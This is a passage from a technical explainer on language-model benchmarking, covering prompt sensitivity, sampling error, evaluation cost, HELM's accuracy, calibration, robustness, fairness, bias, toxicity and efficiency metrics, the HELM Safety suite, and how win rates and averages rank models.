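
Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates when they scored it by the probabilities it gave the answer options. When they let the model write its answer and had an LLM judge compare it with the correct one, accuracy averaged 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005. This change in scoring also made the rankings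 of four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation between rankings from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

Hua and colleagues' results on harder questions don't fully support their conclusion that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of rigid scoring. On GPQA, a graduate-level test, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions, and their verdict was the same under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions. On nearly half the questions, rewording the prompt changed whether the answer was correct, and a better judge can't remove that variation.

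A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's.

### Identical prompts or the best prompt for each model

Giving every model the same prompt can put some at a disadvantage. Liang and colleagues point out that they gave five worked examples to T0++, a model designed to work without any. They suggest that developers state how their models should be tested. But if each developer chooses its own prompt, a model's higher score may only mean that its developer spent longer looking for a good prompt.

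In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the prompting method affects benchmark results. They compared a plain HELM prompt, which had no worked examples and no request for reasoning, against four other methods on six models and seven benchmarks. One method put the same instruction in a different format, and another asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other two were programs that search for helpful worked examples, one of which also rewrites the instruction.

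With the best prompt for each model, average accuracy rose by about 6 points. The gain was 2.3 points for OpenAI's o3 Mini, which already reasons before it answers, and 12.6 for the small Qwen3 4B. The ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks, though not always convincingly. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt and trailed by 78.4% to 80.6% with the best prompt for each, but each score has a margin of error of two to three points. The change on GSM8K is more convincing, as GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 ahead.

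Picking the best of five results on the test questions inflates the gains a little. The averages for each method avoid this problem. HELM's prompt averaged 60.5%, step-by-step reasoning 66.2% and the search programs 66.3%. For these models and tasks, a single prompt that asks every model to reason step by step gives nearly all the benefit of tuning while keeping the results comparable.

### Effort, tools and budgets

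As of 2026, the prompt is only one of the settings that affect test results. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much effort the model spends on it. Testers also decide whether a model may run code or search the web, how many tokens it may use, and which software passes its commands to a computer.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the token budget. The researchers, working mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, used the same software to run six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers.

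| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | Answers to medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
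| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied considerably between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, since a task counted as solved if any submitted answer was right. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give such feedback, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use, though it is probably still too high.

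Newer models generally solved harder tasks at the large budgets, and solved them more reliably. A low fixed budget can therefore hide progress between model generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve over a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget.

Using the same effort setting for every model doesn't make the test conditions equal. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two models answered the same 200 questions at low and high effort. OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis, raising effort from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points for the GPT-6 and Claude models. A few other models lost a point or two at higher settings, which is within the margin of error. *AutoformBench* (2026) also warns against treating one developer's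 "high" as the same amount of computation as another's.

Tools can affect scores as much as the effort setting does. In *The Endless Exam* (2026), a set of open-ended mathematical construction problems whose scores can exceed 100, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.90 on its own and 143.16 with code and web access. The surrounding software also matters. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the choice between three coding programs affected Terminal-Bench scores at least as much as the effort setting did.

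Testing models under "the same conditions" could now mean giving them the same effort label, number of tokens, cost or time, and each choice may favour a different model. HELM's approach of fixing one procedure for every model still works, but readers need to know which of these the evaluators held equal.

### Sampling error

Even with every setting fixed, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating them as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

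$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Take a model that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126, \qquad 0.80 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0126 \approx 0.80 \pm 0.025$$

If a model answers 80% of a random sample of 1,000 questions correctly, its accuracy on the whole pool is plausibly anywhere from 77.5% to 82.5%. With 100 questions, the margin would be about 8 points instead of 2.5. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

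Suppose a second model gets 830 of the same questions right. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of 3.4 points, so the lead could be luck. But questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. Suppose the first model gets 61 questions right that the second gets wrong, and the second gets 91 right that the first gets wrong. Comparing the models question by question then shrinks the margin to 2.4 points, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 and the second model's lead is unlikely to be chance. Miller recommends this paired comparison because it gives more precision without more testing.

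The simple formula for the standard error fails when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large in Miller's data. SQuAD and HELM's QuAC scenario also have several questions per passage.

Randomness in a model's output also adds noise. *evalci* (2026) notes that the same model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

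This kind of confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. With 1,000 independent questions, its margin is at most about 3 points, yet davinci's F1 changed by 26 points when only the worked examples in the prompt were different. A narrow interval around a score from a single prompt can therefore be badly misleading.

### The cost of a run and how to cut it

Adding questions or prompts makes an evaluation cost more. HELM's first evaluation incurred $38,001 in fees and used roughly 19,500 processor hours. Three large commercial models, two from OpenAI and one from AI21 Labs, accounted for three quarters of the fees, and BLOOM alone used 4,200 of the processor hours.

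In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied what can be cut from a suite. They repeatedly drew random samples from HELM's published results for 37 models and checked how often the ranking changed. Drawing different questions hardly affected the ranking, and a tenth of the questions gave almost the same order, but drawing different scenarios changed it a lot. They advise keeping the scenarios and asking fewer questions in each, although HELM Lite, released four months later, dropped most of the original scenarios.

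They also found that a tester can get a more reliable overall score for the same money by asking more questions and drawing one set of worked examples at random for each. HELM instead put every question to a model three times, once with each of three sets. With a random draw, though, the tester can't see how much the examples matter for a given question.

Perlitz and colleagues' own procedure, Flash-HELM, uses the most computation on the best models. It starts by estimating a model's rank from 20 examples. If the model clearly belongs near the bottom, the test ends. Otherwise it continues with 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all the examples. On seven models that they had not used in their analysis, the ranks stayed close to HELM's and the computation fell by a factor of up to 200.

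Using fewer questions makes the results less precise. Low ranks become approximate, which may not matter much. Individual scores are affected more. With 20 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so someone interested in one scenario learns very little from its score. The top ranks lose little precision, because even the full HELM did not reliably separate the best model from the second best.

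Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, borrow a method from school testing. An average over a few questions depends on whether they happen to be hard, so they estimate each question's difficulty $z$ and each model's ability $\theta$ together. In the Rasch model, which they use, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - z)}}$$

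A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is 2 units higher, the chance is 88%. Once the difficulties are known, two models can answer different questions and their scores can still be compared.

Once the difficulty of each question is known, software can also choose questions during the test. A question reveals the most about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of getting it right, and little when the model will almost certainly get it right. The software asks a question with roughly even odds, updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next. Finding the difficulties normally requires answers from many models, so Truong and colleagues trained a program to predict difficulty from a question's text, and its predictions worked about as well. They also trained a language model to write new questions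 of a chosen difficulty.

The researchers fitted the method to 22 datasets from HELM's leaderboards, covering 172 models and 217,268 questions. Choosing questions this way achieved the same reliability as random selection with 53% fewer questions on average, and up to 86% fewer. However, that test used simulated models with randomly drawn abilities, so the savings may be smaller with real models.

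They also report that the Rasch score was far better than a model's average score at predicting which new questions the model would get right (0.78 against 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing). This is limited evidence for the method, because an average gives every question the same chance of success, however hard it is. Stronger evidence is that the method recovered models' overall ability from sets of 100 questions chosen to be easy or hard, on which plain averages were often far off.

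In its basic form, the method reduces a model to a single ability score, the kind of summary HELM set out to avoid. It needs answers that are either right or wrong, so it does not yet suit summaries or essays. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not account for prompts, worked examples or temperature. When each model takes different questions, testers cannot compare models question by question, which would make small differences easier to detect.

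### Publishing the prompts and outputs

Both teams could build on HELM's results because Liang and colleagues released every prompt and completion. Stanford CRFM's software still includes a web page for reading them one by one. A reader who doubts a low score can check whether the model was wrong or only answered in an unexpected format. Researchers can apply a new metric to the old outputs, or compare two models question by question, without running the models again. However, published test items can end up in training data.

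The stored outputs do not show how a model would have answered a different prompt. Companies also update the models behind their services, sometimes without announcing it, so Liang and colleagues recorded the time of each request along with the answer.

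## Measuring calibration, robustness, fairness and other properties besides accuracy

Testers can apply several formulas to the answers a model gives in a scenario. HELM did this in 2022 with seven kinds of metric. Some of them measure what their names suggest, but others measure much less than that.

### How the team chose seven properties

Liang and colleagues went through the calls for papers of AI conferences and listed the properties that each research community studies. The combined list had 32 entries, from accuracy to emotional intelligence. They then sorted the entries by what a tester would have to know in order to measure them:

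- Nine, including privacy, require knowledge of how the developer made the model.
- Nine, including trustworthiness and user experience, require knowledge of the social setting.
- Four, including security, require knowledge of the larger system that contains the model.
- Explainability and provenance require a model with a particular structure, and interpretability requires access to its inner workings.
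- Seven require none of this: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and the speed of answering.

The team kept the last group. As one exception, they added training energy and emissions to the efficiency metrics, because some developers publish enough information to estimate them.

This filter selects properties that are easy to measure from outside the model, which may not be the ones that matter most. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and name user experience among the most important gaps. They also preferred formulas that work the same way on every scenario, even if those were somewhat less precise. They defined outside access generously, assuming that a tester receives each token's probability along with the text, and they could include calibration only because of that assumption.

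### Accuracy

HELM uses "accuracy" to mean the main quality score of each scenario, and the metric varies by task. For multiple-choice questions and classification, it is the share of correct answers. For short free-text answers, it is usually F1, which gives credit for words shared with the reference answer. For summaries, it is ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one.

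The two retrieval scenarios need formulas for ranked lists. In one, the score for a query is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if the top ten contain none. A relevant passage in fourth place therefore scores 0.25. The other scenario has passages graded from 0 to 3 for relevance, and its formula gives less credit for passages further down the list:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\text{grade}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

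A passage with grade 3 adds 3 points if it is ranked first and 1.5 if it is ranked third. Dividing the total by the total for a perfect ordering gives a score between 0 and 1.

Accuracy is measured in different units for different scenarios. The best models scored about 95% on IMDB film reviews and about 40% on the first retrieval scenario, but comparing these scores doesn't show which task they did better. Every accuracy score is also an average over the test items, so a model can score well overall but badly on the items that concern a small group of people.

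### Calibration

A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. HELM takes the model's confidence to be the probability it gave to its own answer. The software sorts the answers by confidence and cuts them into ten groups of equal size. For each group it compares the average confidence, $\hat{p}_i$, with the share of correct answers, $\hat{a}_i$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

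$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i} \frac{n_i}{n} \, \lvert \hat{p}_i - \hat{a}_i \rvert$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of answers in group $i$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and gets three right in each group. With two groups instead of ten, the calculation is

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{5}{10} \times \lvert 0.9 - 0.6 \rvert + \frac{5}{10} \times \lvert 0.6 - 0.6 \rvert = 0.15$$

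A model with a lower ECE can have less useful confidence scores. A second model could give the same confidences but get all five of the 0.9 answers right and only one of the 0.6 answers. Its accuracy would also be 60%, and its ECE would be worse, at 0.25. But a company that used only the 0.9 answers and passed the rest to its staff would get no errors from the second model and two errors in five from the first.

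For this reason HELM also reports selective accuracy, the accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, and the average accuracy over every possible cut-off. Liang and colleagues note that many models assign higher confidence to answers on easy questions than on hard ones, even when their probabilities are wrong.

Chance also affects ECE. With 1,000 answers, each of the ten groups has 100, and the share of correct answers in a group that size often differs from its true value by several percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an ECE of up to about 0.04. Most of the ECEs measured in 2022 were far higher. On HellaSwag, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the highest accuracy, 81.5%, and an ECE of 0.286. On toxicity detection, no model had an ECE below 0.40.

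### Robustness

To measure robustness, HELM alters the test items and checks whether the model still answers correctly. The software lowercases the text, contracts phrases such as "it is", tries to misspell each word with 10% probability, and replaces each space with one to three spaces. In the anatomy question, "ability" might become "abilty". A person would hardly notice most of these changes, and the right answer stays the same.

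The score for an item is the worst result over all its versions, including the original:

$$\text{Robustness} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \, m\big(\text{model}(T_j(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

In this formula $T_j(x_i)$ is version $j$ of item $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $m$ is the scenario's accuracy metric. When answers are simply right or wrong, an item counts only if the model gets every version right. Take four questions with one altered version each:

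| Question | Original | Altered version | Counts as robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | yes |
| 2 | right | wrong | no |
| 3 | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | yes |

The model's accuracy is 75% on the original questions and 75% on the altered ones, but its robustness is 50%. A drop from accuracy to robustness can therefore mean that typing errors make a model worse on average or that its answers are unstable, and the score doesn't separate the two.

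The alterations are also mild. HELM did not test text designed to fool a particular model, which would take many attempts per item, or robustness to unfamiliar kinds of text, which would require knowing what the model was trained on.

For two scenarios, the team could also use contrast sets, whose edits change the right answer. On IMDB, GLM (130B) lost 8.7 points on the contrast set but only 1.7 under the automatic alterations. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-J (6B) had an accuracy of 55% but scored only 3.6% on the contrast set. A program that always answered "yes" would show the same pattern, because it would be right about half the time but never on both versions of a question. Liang and colleagues conclude that automatic alterations may understate how fragile models are. However, contrast sets take human work to make, and few datasets have one.

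### Fairness

One of HELM's two fairness measures reuses the robustness formula with different alterations. The software replaces words of Standard American English with African American English equivalents, swaps gendered pronouns and words such as "grandfather" and "grandmother", and replaces names associated with one race or gender with those associated with another. If a change affects the correct answer, the software changes that too. A model scores badly if these swaps turn its right answers into wrong ones.

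Some drops were large, such as text-davinci-002's fall from 66.7% to 40.0% on RAFT. But a list of substitute words imitates a dialect only crudely, because a dialect also has its own grammar. Liang and colleagues concede this, and they made every possible substitution because they expected that to exaggerate unfairness and so at least reveal it. The method can also understate unfairness, because every altered item starts as a text by or about one group, so any difference in what the groups write about is missed.

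The other way is to compare accuracy between groups directly, which is possible only where the data are labeled by group, as in CivilComments. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was 62.8% accurate on comments that mention Christians and 54.7% on comments that mention Muslims.

Combining metrics can reveal differences between groups that a single metric misses. Meta's OPT (175B) scored 51.3% on comments that mention Black people and 50.8% on those that mention White people, which looks even-handed. With typing errors and similar changes, its scores fell to 8.8% and 24.3%, respectively. Part of the drop comes from the worst-case rule, because a model that guesses on two versions of a comment gets both right only a quarter of the time, but guessing would not explain the difference between the groups.

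### Bias

In HELM, fairness concerns how well a model does a task for different groups, while bias concerns which groups its text mentions, whether or not its answers are right. To measure bias, the software counts words from fixed lists, such as 20 male terms ("he", "father", "uncle") and 20 female ones, over all of a model's outputs on a scenario. It then calculates the total variation distance between each group's share of those words and an equal share, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

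In an example by Liang and colleagues, four sentences about a mathematician and a family contain five male terms and two female ones:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left( \left\lvert \frac{5}{7} - \frac{1}{2} \right\rvert + \left\lvert \frac{2}{7} - \frac{1}{2} \right\rvert \right) \approx 0.214$$

A score of 0 means equal numbers of male and female terms, and 0.5, the maximum for two groups, means only one gender appears. A second version of the metric measures stereotypes by counting gendered terms only in outputs that contain a given word. In the same example, the outputs with the word "mathematician" have three male terms and one female, which gives 0.25. HELM averages this score over long lists of professions and adjectives.

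Counting words is a weak way to measure bias. The formula would also give 0.214 for five female terms and two male ones, so the score doesn't show which group the model favours. A faithful summary of an article about a men's football match gets a high bias score because the article is about men. The lists also omit many gendered words, such as "wife" and "husband", as well as first names.

The measure of racial bias has worse problems. It counts surnames, using lists for White, Hispanic and Asian people but none for Black people. "Jackson" and "Williams" count as White, although many Black Americans have these names. If a model's outputs contain only one listed surname, the score is also 0.667, the maximum for three groups, because all the counted words belong to one group. On NarrativeQA, all but three models scored exactly 0.667. Liang and colleagues note that the models seldom used any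 of the listed names there.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" raises several of the general objections itself. It calls word counts brittle and says the validity of its bias measures "has largely not been verified". The team also published the word lists and every output so that others could try different measures, and the formula accepts a target other than equal shares. This makes it easier to build a better metric, but it doesn't give buyers a reason to choose a model by its 2022 bias score.

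### Toxicity

HELM measures toxicity by sending each output to Perspective API, an online service that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The toxicity score is the share of outputs with an estimated probability of at least 0.5.

Liang and colleagues explain the toxicity metric with an example that also shows how it can fail. One of its three prompts is a sentence about the father of the politician Caspar Weinberger that stops after "was the younger", and the model continues with "son of an immigrant grocer." Perspective API marks this completion as toxic but not the other two, so the toxicity score is one third, although no reasonable reader would object to any of the three.

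Errors like this matter more when real toxicity is rare. On three of the question-answering scenarios, every model's toxicity rate was below 1%. On NarrativeQA, several models reached 2% or 3%, and the team could not tell whether the stories had led to offensive answers or to false alarms. Perspective API also scores each output without its context, and people from different groups disagree about what is toxic.

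Liang and colleagues reply that they chose Perspective API because researchers had studied it thoroughly. Newer classifiers might be better, but their flaws were less well known. Although this is a reasonable way to choose between imperfect tools, it doesn't correct the scores. Differences of a percentage point between models could easily come from the classifier.

### Efficiency

HELM estimates the energy that went into training a model from the number of processors $n$, the power each one draws $W$, the training time $t$ and a factor for cooling and other overheads, which the team set at 1.1:

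$$\text{energy} = n \times W \times t \times 1.1$$

Emissions are the energy used multiplied by the carbon intensity of the local electricity. GPT-J (6B) ran on 128 chips at 0.283 kilowatts each for 35 days, which comes to 33.5 megawatt-hours and about 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Where a model is trained can affect its emissions more than the model itself does. BLOOM and OpenAI's davinci are almost the same size, and by these estimates davinci took 2.7 times as much energy to train. Its emissions were 18 times as high, at 552 tonnes compared with 30, mainly because BLOOM was trained in France, where generating electricity emits little carbon. The figures are rough, and some developers, including AI21 Labs, had published too little about their models for any estimate.

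Speed is hard to compare because a slow reply may only mean that the company's servers are busy. HELM therefore reports two estimates of how long a request takes. The "denoised" time is for the company's own equipment without queues. The "idealised" time is for standard hardware and software, which makes models comparable but is possible only when the developer has published the model's architecture. Both are the time to read the prompt plus a fixed time for each output token.

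For text-davinci-002, one request in the retrieval scenarios took 0.21 seconds. Ranking 30 passages one after another would take over six seconds per search, which is too slow for a search engine. The requests could run in parallel, but at a higher cost.

### The empty cells

The 14 cells that HELM left empty, out of 112, follow a simple pattern.

| Scenarios | Accuracy and efficiency | Calibration, robustness and fairness | Bias and toxicity | Empty cells |
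|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | yes | yes | no | 8 |
| CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | yes | no | yes | 6 |
| The other ten | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

In the four multiple-choice scenarios, the model only picks an option, so there is no text to search for bias or toxicity. In the two summarisation scenarios, many different summaries can be good, so it is unclear how the model's summary should change when a tester changes a name or a dialect in the article. Liang and colleagues did not trust the results they would get from such tests.

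Some of the 98 filled cells give little more information than the empty ones. HELM reports bias and toxicity for 12 scenarios, and in six of these the expected answer is a label such as "Yes" or "Positive". A one-word answer can hardly be toxic or mention more men than women. This partly explains the low average toxicity in the core scenarios.

### How the metrics moved together

Liang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of metrics across 30 models on each scenario. A correlation of 1 means that the two metrics rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

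Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated with one another on every scenario, but the relationship between accuracy and calibration varied. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, with a correlation above 0.8, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where accuracy had a correlation above 0.85 with calibration error. Both scenarios are multiple-choice tests of common sense, so even on similar tests, a model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well calibrated it is.

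Toxicity had almost no relation to the other metrics, since it was close to zero nearly everywhere. Models with higher fairness scores tended to have more gender bias, with an average correlation above 0.5. Liang and colleagues call this a surprising trade-off, but the word counts are a weak measure of bias, so the result may be due more to the metric than to the models. They also found no strong general trade-off between accuracy and speed.

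Individual models could depart sharply from the trend. TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA at 72.6%, but it fell to 38.9% under the robustness alterations. The paper's summary of findings highlights this drop, but its detailed discussion of question answering contradicts it, describing consistent drops of 5 to 10 points and no especially large ones among the most accurate models.

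### Does robustness have to follow accuracy?

The strong correlation between accuracy and robustness may be built into the formula. Robustness can never be higher than accuracy, because the original item is always one of the versions.

Suppose, for example, that a large number of models have accuracies spread evenly from 20% to 80%. When the questions change, each model keeps between half and all of its correct answers, and the share it keeps is unrelated to its accuracy. Accuracy and robustness would still have a correlation of about 0.86, because a model with more right answers has more to keep. If the share ranged only from 70% to 90%, the correlation would be about 0.98.

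The objection is therefore largely correct. The correlation would weaken if the most accurate models were also the most fragile, but we should expect a strong correlation even if accuracy doesn't predict how well a model handles typing errors. The same applies to the fairness scores that use altered items. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends partly on how they measured the two properties, though they still found the link between fairness and accuracy surprising.

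A correlation over 30 models hides differences that can decide which model suits a particular use. The share of correct answers that a model keeps when its inputs are altered is more informative. On NarrativeQA, TNLG v2 kept only 54% of its score. On IMDB, GPT-NeoX (20B) kept 96%, but so many models had scores near 95% that it still dropped from second place in accuracy to outside the top ten in robustness. On HellaSwag, a Cohere model was 1.2 points more accurate than TNLG v2 but almost two points behind it after the fairness alterations.

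### What the later suites kept

In 2023, HELM Lite dropped calibration, robustness and fairness. Liang and colleagues explain in the announcement that the old calibration metric could not be computed for many newer models because their probabilities were no longer available. They stopped altering the test items because robustness and fairness scores had followed accuracy so closely in 2022. That correlation is a good reason to leave the two scores out of a ranking but a weaker reason to stop measuring them, since it comes largely from how the scores are calculated, and some models had lost almost half their score when items were altered.

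That left HELM Lite with one accuracy metric per scenario. HELM Capabilities likewise gives one quality score for each of five abilities, and none of the scores measures calibration, robustness, fairness, bias or toxicity. According to Stanford CRFM, the HELM software still includes metrics for efficiency, bias and toxicity, which researchers can apply in their own tests.

These changes largely ended HELM's practice of applying many metrics to each scenario. Stanford moved safety to a separate suite, which uses different prompts from the capability tests.

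### HELM Safety

The separate suite appeared in November 2024. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) justifies it by citing Röttger and colleagues, who found that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but developers and testers had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024. Even outside evaluations were often hard to check. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, had published results for five models without naming them.

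HELM Safety combines five existing tests. BBQ, the test of social stereotypes from the 2022 suite, is scored by the share of correct answers. HarmBench consists of harmful requests. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, to catch models that refuse too much.

For the other two tests, a program judges whether each reply is safe. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests involving severe harms such as self-harm and violence. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* describes a score from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best, with intermediate ratings possible. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* describes the same scoring for 995 prompts from conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. HELM Safety reuses those prompts unchanged, but a real attacker would adapt to each new model, so a high score shows only that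 the model resists old attacks.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the five scores. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results as of November 2025 for six models that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

| Test | Lowest of the six | Highest of the six |
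|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| BBQ | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Average of all five | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.98, and Grok-4 the lowest, 0.84. Most of that difference comes from HarmBench, on which Grok-4 scored 0.40. Without HarmBench, their averages would be 0.98 and 0.95. Grok-4's HarmBench score is much more alarming than its average suggests, so readers should look at the separate scores. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists both SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team as saturated.

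The BBQ score also leaves out the bias metric HELM used in 2022, which checked whether a model's wrong answers followed a stereotype. Many BBQ questions do not contain enough information for an answer. On those questions, the three most accurate models in 2022 were the only ones whose errors leaned towards common social prejudices, although accuracy alone would have made them look the least biased. Today's models, with scores of 0.93 and above, make fewer errors, but their accuracy still doesn't show whether those errors follow stereotypes.

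### Calibration without token probabilities

None of these later suites measures calibration, although it matters a great deal to anyone who has to decide which answers to check. When a company withholds token probabilities, testers usually ask the model to state its confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 test of expert knowledge, asks for a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer and reports calibration error alongside accuracy.

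They use a slightly different formula, the root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. For the ten answers in the earlier example it gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{5}{10} \times 0.3^2 + \frac{5}{10} \times 0^2} \approx 0.21$$

The expected calibration error for the same answers was 0.15. The newer formula gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so readers can't compare its results directly with HELM's.

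The stated percentage also differs from a token probability. The model generates it as text, and it can change with the wording of the request. It may still be more relevant to users of a chat assistant, because it is the only kind of confidence they see.

Testers can also put the same question to a model many times and treat the share of matching answers as its confidence. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. This works with any model whose output varies, but it takes many more requests, such as 10,000 to ask 1,000 questions ten times each. It also fails when a model repeats the same mistake every time, because the confidence is then 1 even though the answer is wrong.

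HELM's original method still works for models with downloadable weights, since testers can read the probabilities themselves. Those probabilities are harder to interpret for reasoning models, which have usually reached a conclusion before they write the final answer, so the probability of the last token may show only that the answer fits the preceding reasoning. Testers comparing open and closed models therefore have to use stated confidence or repeated answers for both.

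## Combining many results into one ranking

A score matrix ranks one model above another only when that model does at least as well in every cell and better in at least one. This almost never happens, and Liang and colleagues gave no formula for combining HELM's whole grid. They published a separate win rate for each metric, such as accuracy or robustness, which combines results across scenarios but leaves readers to choose between metrics.

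### Mean win rate

A model's mean win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that it wins, averaged over the scenarios. With $m$ models and $n$ scenarios, the formula for model $i$ is

$$\text{win rate}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{number of models that } i \text{ beats on scenario } k}{m-1}$$

The formula uses only the order of the models on each scenario, so it can combine accuracy on multiple-choice questions with ROUGE scores for summaries, even though the two have different units.

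The weakness of the method is that a model's rank can depend on which other models are in the table. Take four invented models and three scenarios:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 80 | 79 | 62 | 60 |
| Scenario 2 | 80 | 79 | 62 | 60 |
| Scenario 3 | 50 | 75 | 62 | 60 |
| Win rate, A and B only | 0.67 | 0.33 | | |
| Win rate, all four models | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Plain average | 70.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 60.0 |

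When A and B are the only models, A leads because it wins two of the three scenarios, and a win by 25 points counts the same as a win by one point. When C and D are added, B leads, although the scores of A and B haven't changed. C and D both score between A and B on scenario 3, so B beats them there and A loses to them. The plain average ranks B first in both cases.

Real models change places in the same way. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, response time and answer length. Averaging ranks (a voting rule called the Borda count) gives the same order as mean win rate. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's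 speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. The paper reports such reversals in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects, though that count doesn't measure how often a typical new model causes one.

Stanford's HELM Lite still ranked models by win rate, but HELM Capabilities, released in March 2025, ranks them by mean score. So do the long-context and Arabic leaderboards that Mai and colleagues published later that year. A mean score suits a leaderboard that keeps growing, because adding a model doesn't change the existing scores or their order.

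### Averages, plain and rescaled

In a plain average, scenarios with widely spread scores influence the ranking more than scenarios with similar scores, even with equal weights. On Stanford's long-context leaderboard of 11 models, scores for answering questions that draw on several documents ran from 0.35 to 0.70, while scores for summarising novels ran only from 0.110 to 0.176. Each task makes up a fifth of the mean, but the question-answering scores have a range about five times as wide, so they separate the models far more. Llama 4 Scout had the best summarisation score but came eighth overall.

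Ranking the same 11 models by win rate instead of mean score, with ties counted as half a win, changes the order near the top. GPT-4.1 is first either way, but GPT-4.1 mini drops from second (mean score 0.530) to fifth (win rate 0.65), and Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth (mean score 0.519) to second (win rate 0.72). Each task had only 100 items, so the data hardly separate these two models, and their order depends on the formula.

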